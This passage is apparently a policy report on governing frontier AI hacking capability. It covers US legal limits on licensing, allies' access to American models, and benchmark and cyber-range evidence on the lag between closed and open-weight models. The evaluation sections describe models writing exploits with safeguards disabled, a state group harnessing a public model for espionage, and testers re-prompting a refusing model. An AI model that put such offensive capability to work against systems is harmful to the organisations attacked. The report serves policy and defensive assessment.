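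Even if the groups can sue, the order they want would be hard to apply because the judge would need a way to decide which of two models is more capable. The order would also stop better tools for defenders, and developers outside the case could carry on. Florida made a narrower request in September, asking a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the motion was still pending in November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Florida's request is much closer to what supporters of independent checks want, but a single judge would have to invent the checks.

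### Limits under the US Constitution

A law that forbids people to publish something without permission is a prior restraint on speech, which American courts rarely allow. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that a mathematician's encryption code was speech. It struck down the 1990s licensing rules for encryption as a prior restraint because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion and applicants too few procedural safeguards. The ruling is not binding, because the full court withdrew it to rehear the case.

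Another appeals court was more willing to allow controls in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). It agreed that code is speech but upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program does. The same reasoning could support a rule against releasing a model that writes working exploits. It would be harder to apply to a hosted model's written answers, which people read as well as run. The law on both is unsettled.

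Drafters can reduce the risk by copying the safeguards that the Supreme Court required for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Officials must decide quickly, carry the burden of proof and face prompt review by a judge. The FRONTIER Act is stronger on the burden of proof than on review. Until a final order replaces a provisional one, courts may review the provisional order only on claims that the emergency section, or the Secretary's authority under the Act, is unconstitutional. A developer could therefore lose up to 45 days of sales before a judge looked at the facts.

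Disclosure rules are legally safer, but developers can challenge them too. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), an appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderate controversial content. Test results on hacking are more factual than opinions about hate speech, so a law requiring developers to disclose them has a better chance of surviving a challenge.

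The other limit is on who may create a licensing system. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides a question of vast economic and political significance. Deciding whether the most capable AI models may go on sale would very likely qualify. An agency that based a licensing system on an old, general statute would be in a weak legal position, and an executive order can't give it authority that Congress hasn't. Congress must also give the agency a principle to follow, but courts have accepted very broad ones. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would probably pass both tests, because it specifies the official, the danger and the remedies.

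### Slow rules, large firms and foreign models

Critics say that rules for AI are out of date by the time they take effect. The FRONTIER Act, for example, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and officials may raise that threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, the law won't cover them. Legislators can avoid this problem by naming the dangerous ability in the law and letting officials update the tests for it, as the AI Incident Reporting Act does.

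Mandatory audits would still take time to begin. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act on 1 March 2027, the Commerce Department would have until late August to write the rules for verifiers. The largest developers would then have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. By Anthropic's June estimate, competitors will have matched Mythos well before then, so these audits could help only with later models. States can sometimes move faster, which is why many of their legislators oppose a federal freeze on state AI laws. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, said that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

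Another objection is that regulation protects the companies that are already ahead. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, told the same panel that inconsistent state rules cost small businesses the most. It also looks suspicious that Anthropic drafted rules it could easily afford to follow. But the FRONTIER Act requires a company to hire an auditor only if it spends $1 billion on AI in three years, and a company with that much money can pay for one. The objection is stronger against a licence, because a wait of several months would hurt a challenger with nothing to sell more than an established developer whose last model is still earning money.

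Foreign open-weight models are the hardest to regulate. Washington could order Moonshot to stop distributing Kimi, but it would struggle to collect a fine in China. The EU can regulate any developer that offers a model in Europe, and it does not exempt open-weight models that pose systemic risks. Neither the US nor the EU can recall copies that people already have.

Supporters reply that the law still covers the strongest models, which are American and run on their developers' servers, and that better security would make these models harder to steal or imitate. Anthropic wants developers to report attempts at distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on another model's answers. The FRONTIER Act extends emergency orders to models trained this way, but only if their builders are connected to the original developer or knowingly work with it. The order would not bind a Chinese laboratory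 that copied a banned model on its own, and only the laboratory's own government could make it stop.

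## The view that other countries need guaranteed access or models of their own

The bills before Congress would protect American developers and the American public, but none would give a hospital in Lyon any say if officials in Washington decided to cut off foreigners' access to a model. Many people in countries that depend on American models therefore want either a promise of continued access or a model that no other country can switch off.

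Suppose the firm that maintains a hospital's network starts using an American model to search its software for flaws and sort its security alerts. The model works so well that the firm stops replacing analysts who leave. One Friday evening, a US government order cuts off the firm's access. The order doesn't affect the attackers, who use a Chinese model they have downloaded. The same could happen to a bank or a power company.

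Part of this happened in June, when the export order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The British MP Al Carns complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). They had only had access for three days, so few can have depended on it yet.

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), of the University of Surrey, warn in *Sovereign by necessity?* that a state can lose access to the best models for defence while attackers keep models nearly as good. They accept that the danger is mostly in the future, because most successful break-ins still result from basic failings. Dependent states also benefit from other people's work with the models. When Microsoft patches a flaw that Mythos found, users in Lyon can install the patch as soon as users in Boston can. But Microsoft will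 not search a French savings bank's own payment code or the control software of a Polish power grid, so the bank and the grid operator need someone with a strong model to do it.

### Hubs and chokepoints

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) sets out the theory behind this worry, explaining how states can use global business networks to coerce one another. Companies tend to join the network that already has the most members, so a few hubs carry most of the traffic. In the 1970s, American and European banks built SWIFT, a messaging service for payments, partly because they feared depending on a system owned by one New York bank. By 2016, about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries depended on SWIFT.

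A government with legal authority over a network hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. Both require laws and agencies that can force the hub's operators to comply. In 2019 they judged that the United States could spy on the internet through American companies but had no legal means of making those companies cut other countries off.

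Woodward and Rogoyski argue that frontier AI now fits this pattern. The hub is a handful of products and the cloud services that run them, and the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind such models. In their view, the June order closed a chokepoint. The order went further than Farrell and Newman had thought possible for the internet, since officials used export law to make an American company cut off foreigners. Customers who reached the models through large cloud platforms lost access too, because the order applied to the supplier.

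Relying on American models also exposes other countries to the panopticon effect. A foreign bank that scans its code with a hosted American model sends the code to an American company and gets back a list of its flaws. Farrell and Newman describe PRISM, a surveillance programme under which US agencies could compel technology companies to produce records about foreigners. It is unclear whether any agency has asked an AI company for such lists. A guarantee of uninterrupted access would not reduce this risk, and could increase it by sending more foreign code through American servers.

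The comparison with SWIFT is weaker here because AI models are easier to leave. A bank can leave SWIFT only if the banks it pays move too, whereas a hospital can change models on its own. Dependence on American AI comes mainly from the shortage of good models elsewhere, so it would shrink quickly if a comparable one appeared. Farrell and Newman expect threatened states to look for such alternatives and think the United States would lose the most if its allies did so.

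### Complaints from banks, ministers and the G7

Bank supervisors were among the first to complain. On 21 April Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's Bundesbank, said that all relevant institutions should have Mythos "to avoid competitive distortions", according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). A week later the Bundesbank's chief supervisor urged the EU to seek access for European banks, as Reuters reported in *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says* (2026). Spain's economy minister, Carlos Cuerpo, raised the issue of access before a meeting of euro-area finance ministers in May, according to The Star's *Euro finance chiefs want Mythos access to prepare defences* (2026). Startmag's *Why European banks fear Claude Mythos from Anthropic* noted that Japan had access before Europe did.

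These officials wanted European banks to have access to Mythos, partly for security and partly so that American banks would not gain an advantage. They did not want it released to everyone. Nagel also called for measures against misuse, and Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, praised Anthropic for limiting access. Mistral, the French AI developer, began building a model for the banks that Anthropic had left out. By June it was reportedly in talks to raise $3.5 billion, though its models still lagged behind American ones, according to Nolan.

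After the export order, critics shifted from complaining that other countries were excluded to complaining that their access was unreliable. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) argued that the "kill switch" was no longer hypothetical and that Europe should build frontier models. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the order was "inaugurating an era" in which the United States uses AI as a weapon against its allies.

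The G7 leaders met in Evian that week. President Macron of France welcomed Washington's recognition that the models could be dangerous but called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction, according to WOKV's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026). He warned that nobody would buy American AI if they feared losing it at any moment, according to Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. The leaders discussed giving "trusted partners", either countries or companies, access to the most advanced American models. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, wanted the technology to be available to all countries, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026).

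On 22 June the cyber security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand jointly warned that they expected frontier models to transform attack and defence within months (NSA, *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement*, 2026). They told organisations to patch faster, disconnect systems that don't need to be online, deal with unsupported software, tighten logins and rehearse for break-ins. They also urged defenders to use AI because adversaries already do. They did not discuss which models allied defenders would get, although Anthropic's two newest were switched off for all customers that day.

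Allies have since gained access, but slowly and not to everything. British banks still lacked Mythos in mid-July, according to Seers in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had Mythos 5 by 10 September, more than three months after Anthropic first proposed giving it access. It did not get Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released nine days earlier, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

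Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the first foreign bodies to test the original Mythos, did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release. ECO's *Meses depois do lançamento, Anthropic disponibiliza Mythos à União Europeia* (2026) cites a British government source who told the Financial Times that security officials feared this would happen again. The institute has since tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, so it still has access to some American models, but it cannot count on access to each new one.

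### Five options and their costs

The table uses estimates from Woodward and Rogoyski, who stress that the figures are uncertain.

| Option | Approximate cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A negotiated guarantee of access | Mostly political, such as limits on cooperation with China | The producer state can break it |
| Models on domestic servers | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | The chips are foreign, and so is the licence for a closed model |
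| An open-weight model as insurance | Under $10 million to adapt one, plus servers | It is weaker than the best closed models at cyber tasks |
| Pooled regional computing | €200 billion target for the EU's programme | Members must share control and still import chips |
| Training a frontier model | Over $1 billion for a single large training run by 2027, plus data centres | Competitors soon overtake it |

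A guarantee of access would cost the least money. Woodward and Rogoyski want it to include published grounds for restricting access, consultation before any restriction, exceptions for allies, and remedies if the producer state breaks the guarantee. Dependent states have some bargaining power, since the Dutch company ASML leads the world in the machines that print advanced chips and American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad. But the producer state can also set conditions. The United Arab Emirates, for example, had to accept limits on its cooperation with China.

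A guarantee is also only as reliable as the government that gives it. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a framework that gave 18 close allies preferential access to American AI technology. The Trump administration rescinded it in May, before its main obligations took effect. A treaty with penalties would be harder to abandon, but a payment made after a cut-off would come too late to help a hospital already under attack.

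Hosting an American model at home does not guarantee access to it. If a French data centre runs one under licence, an order to the American developer can still end the service. To prevent that, France would need its own copy of the weights, and none of the three leading American companies offers one. In practice, a domestic service protected from such an order therefore has to run an open-weight model, and it will usually still run on American chips. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index of national AI projects in which about 70 per cent had a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American.

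An open-weight model works as insurance only if the country keeps a copy on its own disks, where nobody can take it back. In July the United States was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, which could have closed the services that host them. The country also needs enough hardware to run the model. For Kimi K3, Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips.

Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that important organisations use two suppliers, preferably from different producer states, and regularly practise switching to an open-weight model. If the firm in Lyon had done this, it would have had a weaker model that Friday evening instead of none. This is probably the best option on the list for a country with little money.

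Countries can afford more computing power if they pool their resources. The EU's InvestAI programme includes "gigafactories", computing centres with about 100,000 AI chips each, compared with about 550,000 at SpaceX's Colossus 2. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in November that Europe now plans seven gigafactories, for about €30 billion. European industry pays roughly twice as much for electricity as American industry. The Commission's wider package of June aims for €422 billion of investment over a decade, but the Commission had not settled who would pay. Under the package, only about 10 per cent of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European sovereignty standard. The economist Cristina Caffarra called it "very feeble", Nolan reports. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wants to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and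 Britain as well.

Training a frontier model is the only option that could make a country fully independent of foreign developers, but few countries could keep doing it. The cost of the final training run has grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year since 2020, so at that rate a budget that covers a whole run this year would cover less than a third of one next year. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power, while Isambard-AI, the supercomputer at the centre of Britain's public AI programme, uses about 5 megawatts.

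However, better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a determined country can build something like last year's best model. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, told Nolan that Europe should concentrate on smaller, more efficient models. She doubts that closing a gap of a few percentage points would justify the cost of a race.

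Last year's model is good enough to sort alerts, rank patches and review much ordinary code, but it is less useful against an attacker whose newer model finds flaws it misses. Even so, Woodward and Rogoyski think that a poor country would almost certainly gain more security today by fixing basic weaknesses than by training a model. The Five Eyes agencies gave similar advice, so most governments have good reason to fund patching before they buy chips to train models.

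### Encryption and satellite navigation

American controls on strong encryption failed because researchers published the methods and programmers shared the code, and Washington had largely dismantled them by 2000. Countries that depend on American AI models might likewise get the technology by waiting, but Woodward and Rogoyski point out that a control that fails slowly can still do harm in the meantime. A bank that gets a Mythos-class model a year late is exposed during that year to anyone who got one sooner.

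Satellite navigation suggests that even allies will build their own systems if they can. For years the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe, China and Russia together spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, Galileo, BeiDou and GLONASS. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that assurances from a producer state are never fully credible. They expect the problem to be worse for AI, because private companies own the models and must answer to shareholders and creditors as well as their government.

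The Galileo precedent shows that allies will try to become independent, but it is weaker evidence about whether they will succeed with AI. Galileo began offering services only in 2016. It was still worth building because a satellite that gives accurate positions remains useful for many years, whereas a country that took 16 years to match Mythos Preview would have an obsolete model.

### China as a rival and a supplier

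China builds its own AI models, but it too lacked access to the strongest American ones. At a conference in Singapore in April, a member of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for access to Mythos, and Anthropic refused. US officials were nearly certain that Beijing had approved the request. The Chinese embassy in Washington said it knew nothing about the request and denied that it came from the government.

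In Beijing's view, the refusal left Chinese companies unable to search their own software with a tool that American agencies already had. Just Security predicted that this would push Chinese developers to catch up by any available means, including distillation. In September, American agencies accused China-based companies of distilling US models on an "industrial scale", according to the NSA's *News & Highlights* (2026). China would have wanted to catch up anyway, so the refusal probably just made the effort more urgent.

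Countries that use Chinese models in case Washington cuts off access to American ones also run the risk that Beijing will restrict access. China has its own export controls and could stop its companies from publishing the weights of future models, for example after someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. Existing copies would still work, but they would fall further behind newer models each month.

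The United States and China also have reasons to talk. Just Security argued in the spring that safeguards protect people only if every capable model has them, including Chinese open-weight ones, and that this would take negotiation. It said AI security might come up at the summit between President Trump and President Xi then planned for 14 May. An agreement to keep strong hacking models away from criminals would make hospitals everywhere safer. But if China agreed to stop publishing the weights of its best models, countries that depend on foreign models would lose their fallback, perhaps without having had a say in the negotiations.

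### Proposals for international inspection

Countries without frontier models could also ask for a right to know what the models can do. At the G7 summit, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for an international forum that would set accepted testing standards, provide impartial analysis of capabilities and risks, and help countries cooperate. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, said the consensus at the summit was only that "we need something". Woodward and Rogoyski propose shared rules on continued access, emergency exceptions for defenders, and restraint in using access as a weapon. Neither proposal includes inspectors with a legal right to enter laboratories, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors have at nuclear sites.

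Real inspection would give a dependent state more than it has now, though less than access to the model. If inspectors found that a new model could break into a common type of hospital system, they could warn health ministries before its release, and the ministries would not need the model. Britain's institute already does some of this work, but the Mythos 5.1 episode suggests that it needs the developer's consent. A treaty could require developers to allow inspection.

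It would be hard to get the United States to sign an inspection agreement. The NSA classifies its tests, and under an agreement it would have to let foreigners examine models that it may want to use for spying. Inspectors would also learn a lot about how to attack the systems they were trying to protect.

### The risk of leakage

The producer state's best reply to these demands is that every extra user is another way for the capability to leak. An employee abroad might lend out a login, or a company might collect the model's answers to train a model of its own. American investigators cannot easily search an office in another country, and some governments can force a company to hand over its account. Stolen weights would be worse than a misused account, because the developer could not cut off access to them.

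This reply is a very good reason not to put the weights of Mythos in dozens of foreign data centres, but a weaker reason to deny a well-run German bank hosted access, because the developer can monitor the account and close it. Nationality is also a poor guide to security. Outsiders got into Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors in April, when most of the approved organisations were American.

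Diplomats at the G7 replied that sharing with trusted partners would help keep China behind, according to The National. Sharing could give allies less reason to rely on Chinese models, but it would not stop a careless ally from leaking an American one. Von der Leyen made a better appeal to American self-interest when she told the summit that European and American financial systems are connected. If criminals bring down a large European bank, American banks that trade with it may lose money too.

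Anthropic's code-scanning product is a partial solution, because its users cannot ask the model for an attack. A savings bank in Lyon could use such a service with little risk of leaking the model's hacking ability. But the bank would still have to send its code to an American company, and officials in Washington could end the service.

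## How large is the lead, and how fast does it close?

All five positions depend on how long attackers will have to wait for a model as good as the best American ones. If the wait is six months, a company can reasonably give a few hundred chosen defenders access to its model first. If it is three weeks, restricting access mainly hurts the people left out. If it is five years, Congress has time to pass a law and France has a good reason to train its own model. Nobody can observe the wait directly, because attackers don't announce which models they use. Researchers estimate it by giving different models the same tests and comparing release dates.

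### What the tests measure

The simplest test is a capture-the-flag task, in which a model must break into a small target system and retrieve hidden text. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has about 95 of these tasks at four levels of difficulty. A data analyst who knows little about security might manage the easiest, while the hardest usually require someone with ten years' experience. Each task tests a narrow skill, such as working out what a program does without its source code.

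No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Within weeks AISI had also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 71.4 per cent against 68.6 per cent for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Mythos Preview's two scores differ by 4.4 percentage points, more than the 2.8 points between the two models, so the test can't show which model was better, but it does show that a second company had caught up on this kind of task almost at once.

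Exploit-writing benchmarks give a model a known flaw and test whether it can write a working attack. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages. A model earns some credit for making the flawed code run, more for crashing it, and still more for reading or changing memory that should be off limits. It gets full marks only for arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code they choose on the target. A model can therefore score 30 per cent without completing an attack.

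ExploitGym is broader, with 898 flaws in V8, the Linux operating system and ordinary programs, but it switches off some standard protections. Its designers think that only 60 to 70 per cent of the flaws allow a full attack. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157, which is 17 per cent of all the flaws and about 27 per cent of those that probably allow a full attack.

The test closest to a real break-in is a cyber range, or simulated network. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has about 20 machines and a chain of 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. The later version also completed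 a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts.

These networks were easy targets. The designers had planted a route through them, the model started with access to the network, and no one was there to respond to alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies. American models are also usually tested with their safeguards switched off, so the scores show what an approved user, someone who stole the model or someone with a working jailbreak could do. An ordinary customer would get much less help from the model.

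### Was Mythos Preview overhyped?

Mythos Preview wrote 181 Firefox exploits in a test where Opus 4.6 wrote two. Sceptics object that most of the 181 relied on the same two bugs, so the figure counts successful attempts rather than different ways into the browser. Because Opus 4.6 almost always failed in the same test, the comparison is still good evidence that Mythos Preview was far better at turning a promising flaw into an attack. It is poor evidence that Mythos Preview could do so with most flaws.

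Other tests support the claim about exploits. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them on exploit writing, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with an uncertainty range of three to thirteen months, and GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal because they looked at results for an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, or at tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. ExploitBench was hard enough to show a difference between them. According to Mosk's *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gave Mythos Preview 57.2 per cent and GPT-5.5 40.7 per cent.

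The sceptics have a better case on finding flaws. AISLE, a start-up, says that even some small open models recognise several of the flaws Anthropic presented in April, although recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of code for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it searched better than the earlier tools. Anthropic's partners reported serious flaws in much greater numbers after April, but they had credits from Anthropic to search with. Epoch AI could not tell how much of the increase came from the model rather than the credits.

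Partners who praised the model also described its limits. Mozilla rated it on par with elite security researchers but said it had found no new classes of flaw. Early users told Axios that much still depended on the people who direct the models and check their results (*Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*, 2026). Critics had called an explainer video by Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast alarmist. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he put the odds that people had overstated the model's abilities at "50/50".

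On this evidence, Anthropic was right about exploits, but it probably gave the public too strong an impression of how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. Earlier models were already good at that. Mythos Preview's main advantage in finding flaws may be that it proves a flaw is real by exploiting it, which saves the maintainer time.

In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says the model fits the trend given its size and the time that had passed, but he thinks developers' renewed ability to build larger models is a break in the trend. If he is right, competitors need money and chips to catch up, rather than a secret method. OpenAI and Google have both, while most Chinese developers have less of them.

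### The newest American models

*Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench by September. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers during training, so it built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public between June and August. Astra scored 39.0 per cent on these, against 11.5 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The drop from 100 to 39 is a good reason to distrust any model's high score on a benchmark whose answers have been public for a while, though the newer flaws may simply be harder. Astra also found two zero-days during the test and used them in an attack.

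Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, worked with OpenAI to try Astra on current, real software with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra met 86 of 226 objectives and GPT-5.6 Sol met 34. Astra broke into a widely used database, for example. Neither model met any objective at the hardest level, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. But OpenAI reports that in tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. The two firms may mean different things by "hardened", or the experts may have helped Astra. Either way, well-protected systems may be within reach.

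Astra was hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at avoiding detection, scoring 52 per cent on evasion against Sol's 51 per cent. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found in March that models' attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. An organisation with people monitoring its network may therefore be much safer than the test networks were.

AISI published its most difficult test so far on 1 December. The test, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The company's office, administrative and research systems are separate, its internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and its machines run automatic protection software. AISI did not deliberately leave a way in. The model started with a computer connected to the network but no login, and had to obtain the scrambled password of the research section's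 main administrator. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months on the test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it.

GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successful runs on AISI's hardened cyber range took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The slower GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, at a median cost of $429. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) describes a rapid advance since April, when the best model could only sometimes finish a far weaker network.

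The test conditions still favoured the models in several ways. AISI had disabled their safeguards, nobody responded to the attack, and an important Windows protection for passwords was off because it worked badly in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models disguise their connections as internal and skip the outer machines. The network was small and had no cloud services, unlike most companies' systems. Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he called it a significant step up and told British organisations to reassess their risks.

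### The best downloadable models

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, was probably the first open-weight model to finish "The Last Ones" within AISI's budget. It finished in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished in six or seven. According to UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, the leading open-weight model a month earlier. It scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, all for partial progress. It achieved full code execution on none of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models averaged 20.

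Kimi K3 could thus get a long way into a weak network but could not write the most dangerous kind of exploit. A criminal attacking poorly secured clinics may need only the first ability. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain the difference. If so, American filters may have helped preserve the lead by blocking answers that the developer could have used for training.

A month later, the Chinese company Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3. It published the weights about two weeks after that, once selected security partners had had a chance to test the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

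The headline is only partly right. GLM-5.3 did beat the American models on CyberGym, a test in which a model must crash a program by using a known flaw, with 84.5 per cent against 83.8 and 83.6. But Epoch AI had judged in June that CyberGym was close to its maximum and could no longer separate the best models. On harder tests GLM-5.3 was well behind, according to the results that Z.ai published in *GLM-5.3*:

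| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym, six-hour limit |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 24.4% | 39 of 869 |
| Kimi K3 | 32.2% | 70 of 869 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 130 of 869 |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 | 78.0% | 247 of 869 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.5% | 293 of 869 |

GLM-5.3's 54.4 per cent is close to the 57.2 per cent CAISI gave Mythos Preview. The scores are probably not quite comparable, because Z.ai tested its own model and counted every step GLM-5.3 reached in any of several rounds. If they were comparable, an open-weight model would have taken under five months to nearly match Mythos Preview at writing browser exploits.

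Even so, Z.ai more than doubled its ExploitBench score in two months through further training alone. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, which came out in June. Z.ai had rewarded the model for finding flaws, but its skill at exploiting them grew faster than the company expected, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Other developers could probably do the same with a base model they already have.

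Open-weight models are also cheap to run. A full attempt at "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than the others, but about 70 attempts with it cost as much as one with Opus. It sometimes refused a task, and the testers asked again.

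### The software around the model

A model needs other software, called a harness or scaffold, to attack anything. The harness gives the model tools, stores what it has learned, selects its next step and checks whether an attack worked. If a good harness can make up for a weaker model, as Hugging Face suggested, attackers may not need to wait for an open-weight model as capable as Mythos.

In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) put a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer inside a system with components built by experts. The system found all nine weaknesses they had planted in a program. Without those components, the same model found none that they could confirm with a crash, though it pointed to the right line of code for two. They conclude that offensive capability belongs to the whole system, and that governments that restrict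 only the model are missing part of it.

The experiment shows that testers can easily credit a model with work that other software did, but not that a small model can replace Mythos. The experts built their knowledge of what kinds of weakness to look for into the system, and nine planted flaws in one program are much easier to find than an unknown flaw in a browser.

Riegler and colleagues cite stronger evidence from AgentFlow, a project that automatically searches for better harnesses. The same model's success rate on 89 computing tasks ranged from about 20 to 80 per cent depending on the harness. AgentFlow also used an open-weight model to find ten zero-days in a real web browser, two of them critical. This took 192 specialised chips for a week, which a government or a rich criminal group could afford but a teenager could not.

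Attackers have already built such systems. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group put a framework of mostly open-source tools around one of Anthropic's public models and used the model to do an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work in a spying campaign. The group got into only a few of about 30 targets, and people had to check the model's work because it invented some results.

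So the lead over skilled attackers is probably shorter than a comparison of models without harnesses suggests. But defenders can build harnesses too, with better models inside. A good harness also helps the best models, so it doesn't necessarily close the gap between a group with Mythos and one with Kimi.

### What the estimates of the lag compare

Anthropic's estimate of six to twelve months, made on 2 June, covers December 2026 to June 2027. It includes closed models as well as downloadable ones, so a strong model that a competitor released with good safeguards would count even if criminals could not use it.

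AISI's report on open-weight models estimates, retrospectively, that they trail closed models by four to seven months. AISI matched an open-weight model to the earlier closed model with similar scores and counted the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Opus 4.6 from February on single tasks and Opus 4.5 from November 2025 on simulated networks. The same method had given gaps of six to ten months for most of 2025. The July CAISI assessment independently found that GLM-5.2's cyber skills were similar to those of Opus 4.6.

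The most recent figure comes from Epoch AI. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind the best closed models on Epoch's combined index.

| Estimate | Starting point | End point | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Date of the forecast | Many other developers match Mythos | 6 to 12 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Release of a closed model | Release of an open-weight model with similar scores | 4 to 7 months |
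| Barry, November 2026 | Closed models reach a level on the index | GLM-5.3 reaches the same level | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates measure different things, so they don't contradict one another. AISI's is often more useful for defenders, since anyone can download an open-weight model and misuse it. But every closed model it matched came out before Mythos Preview, and AISI warns that the result does not predict whether open-weight models will make the same jump as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

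If open-weight developers had repeated that jump on the same schedule, they would have matched Mythos Preview between August and November. Six to seven months before GLM-5.3's August release is January or February, before Mythos Preview, so on Epoch AI's broad index the best open-weight model had still not caught up in November, although it had come close on one exploit test. This suggests that open-weight models are taking longer to match Mythos Preview than AISI's range, and that Anthropic's forecast was reasonable. Glasswing's launch partners had a slightly longer lead because, according to Mosk, they were already using the model in March.

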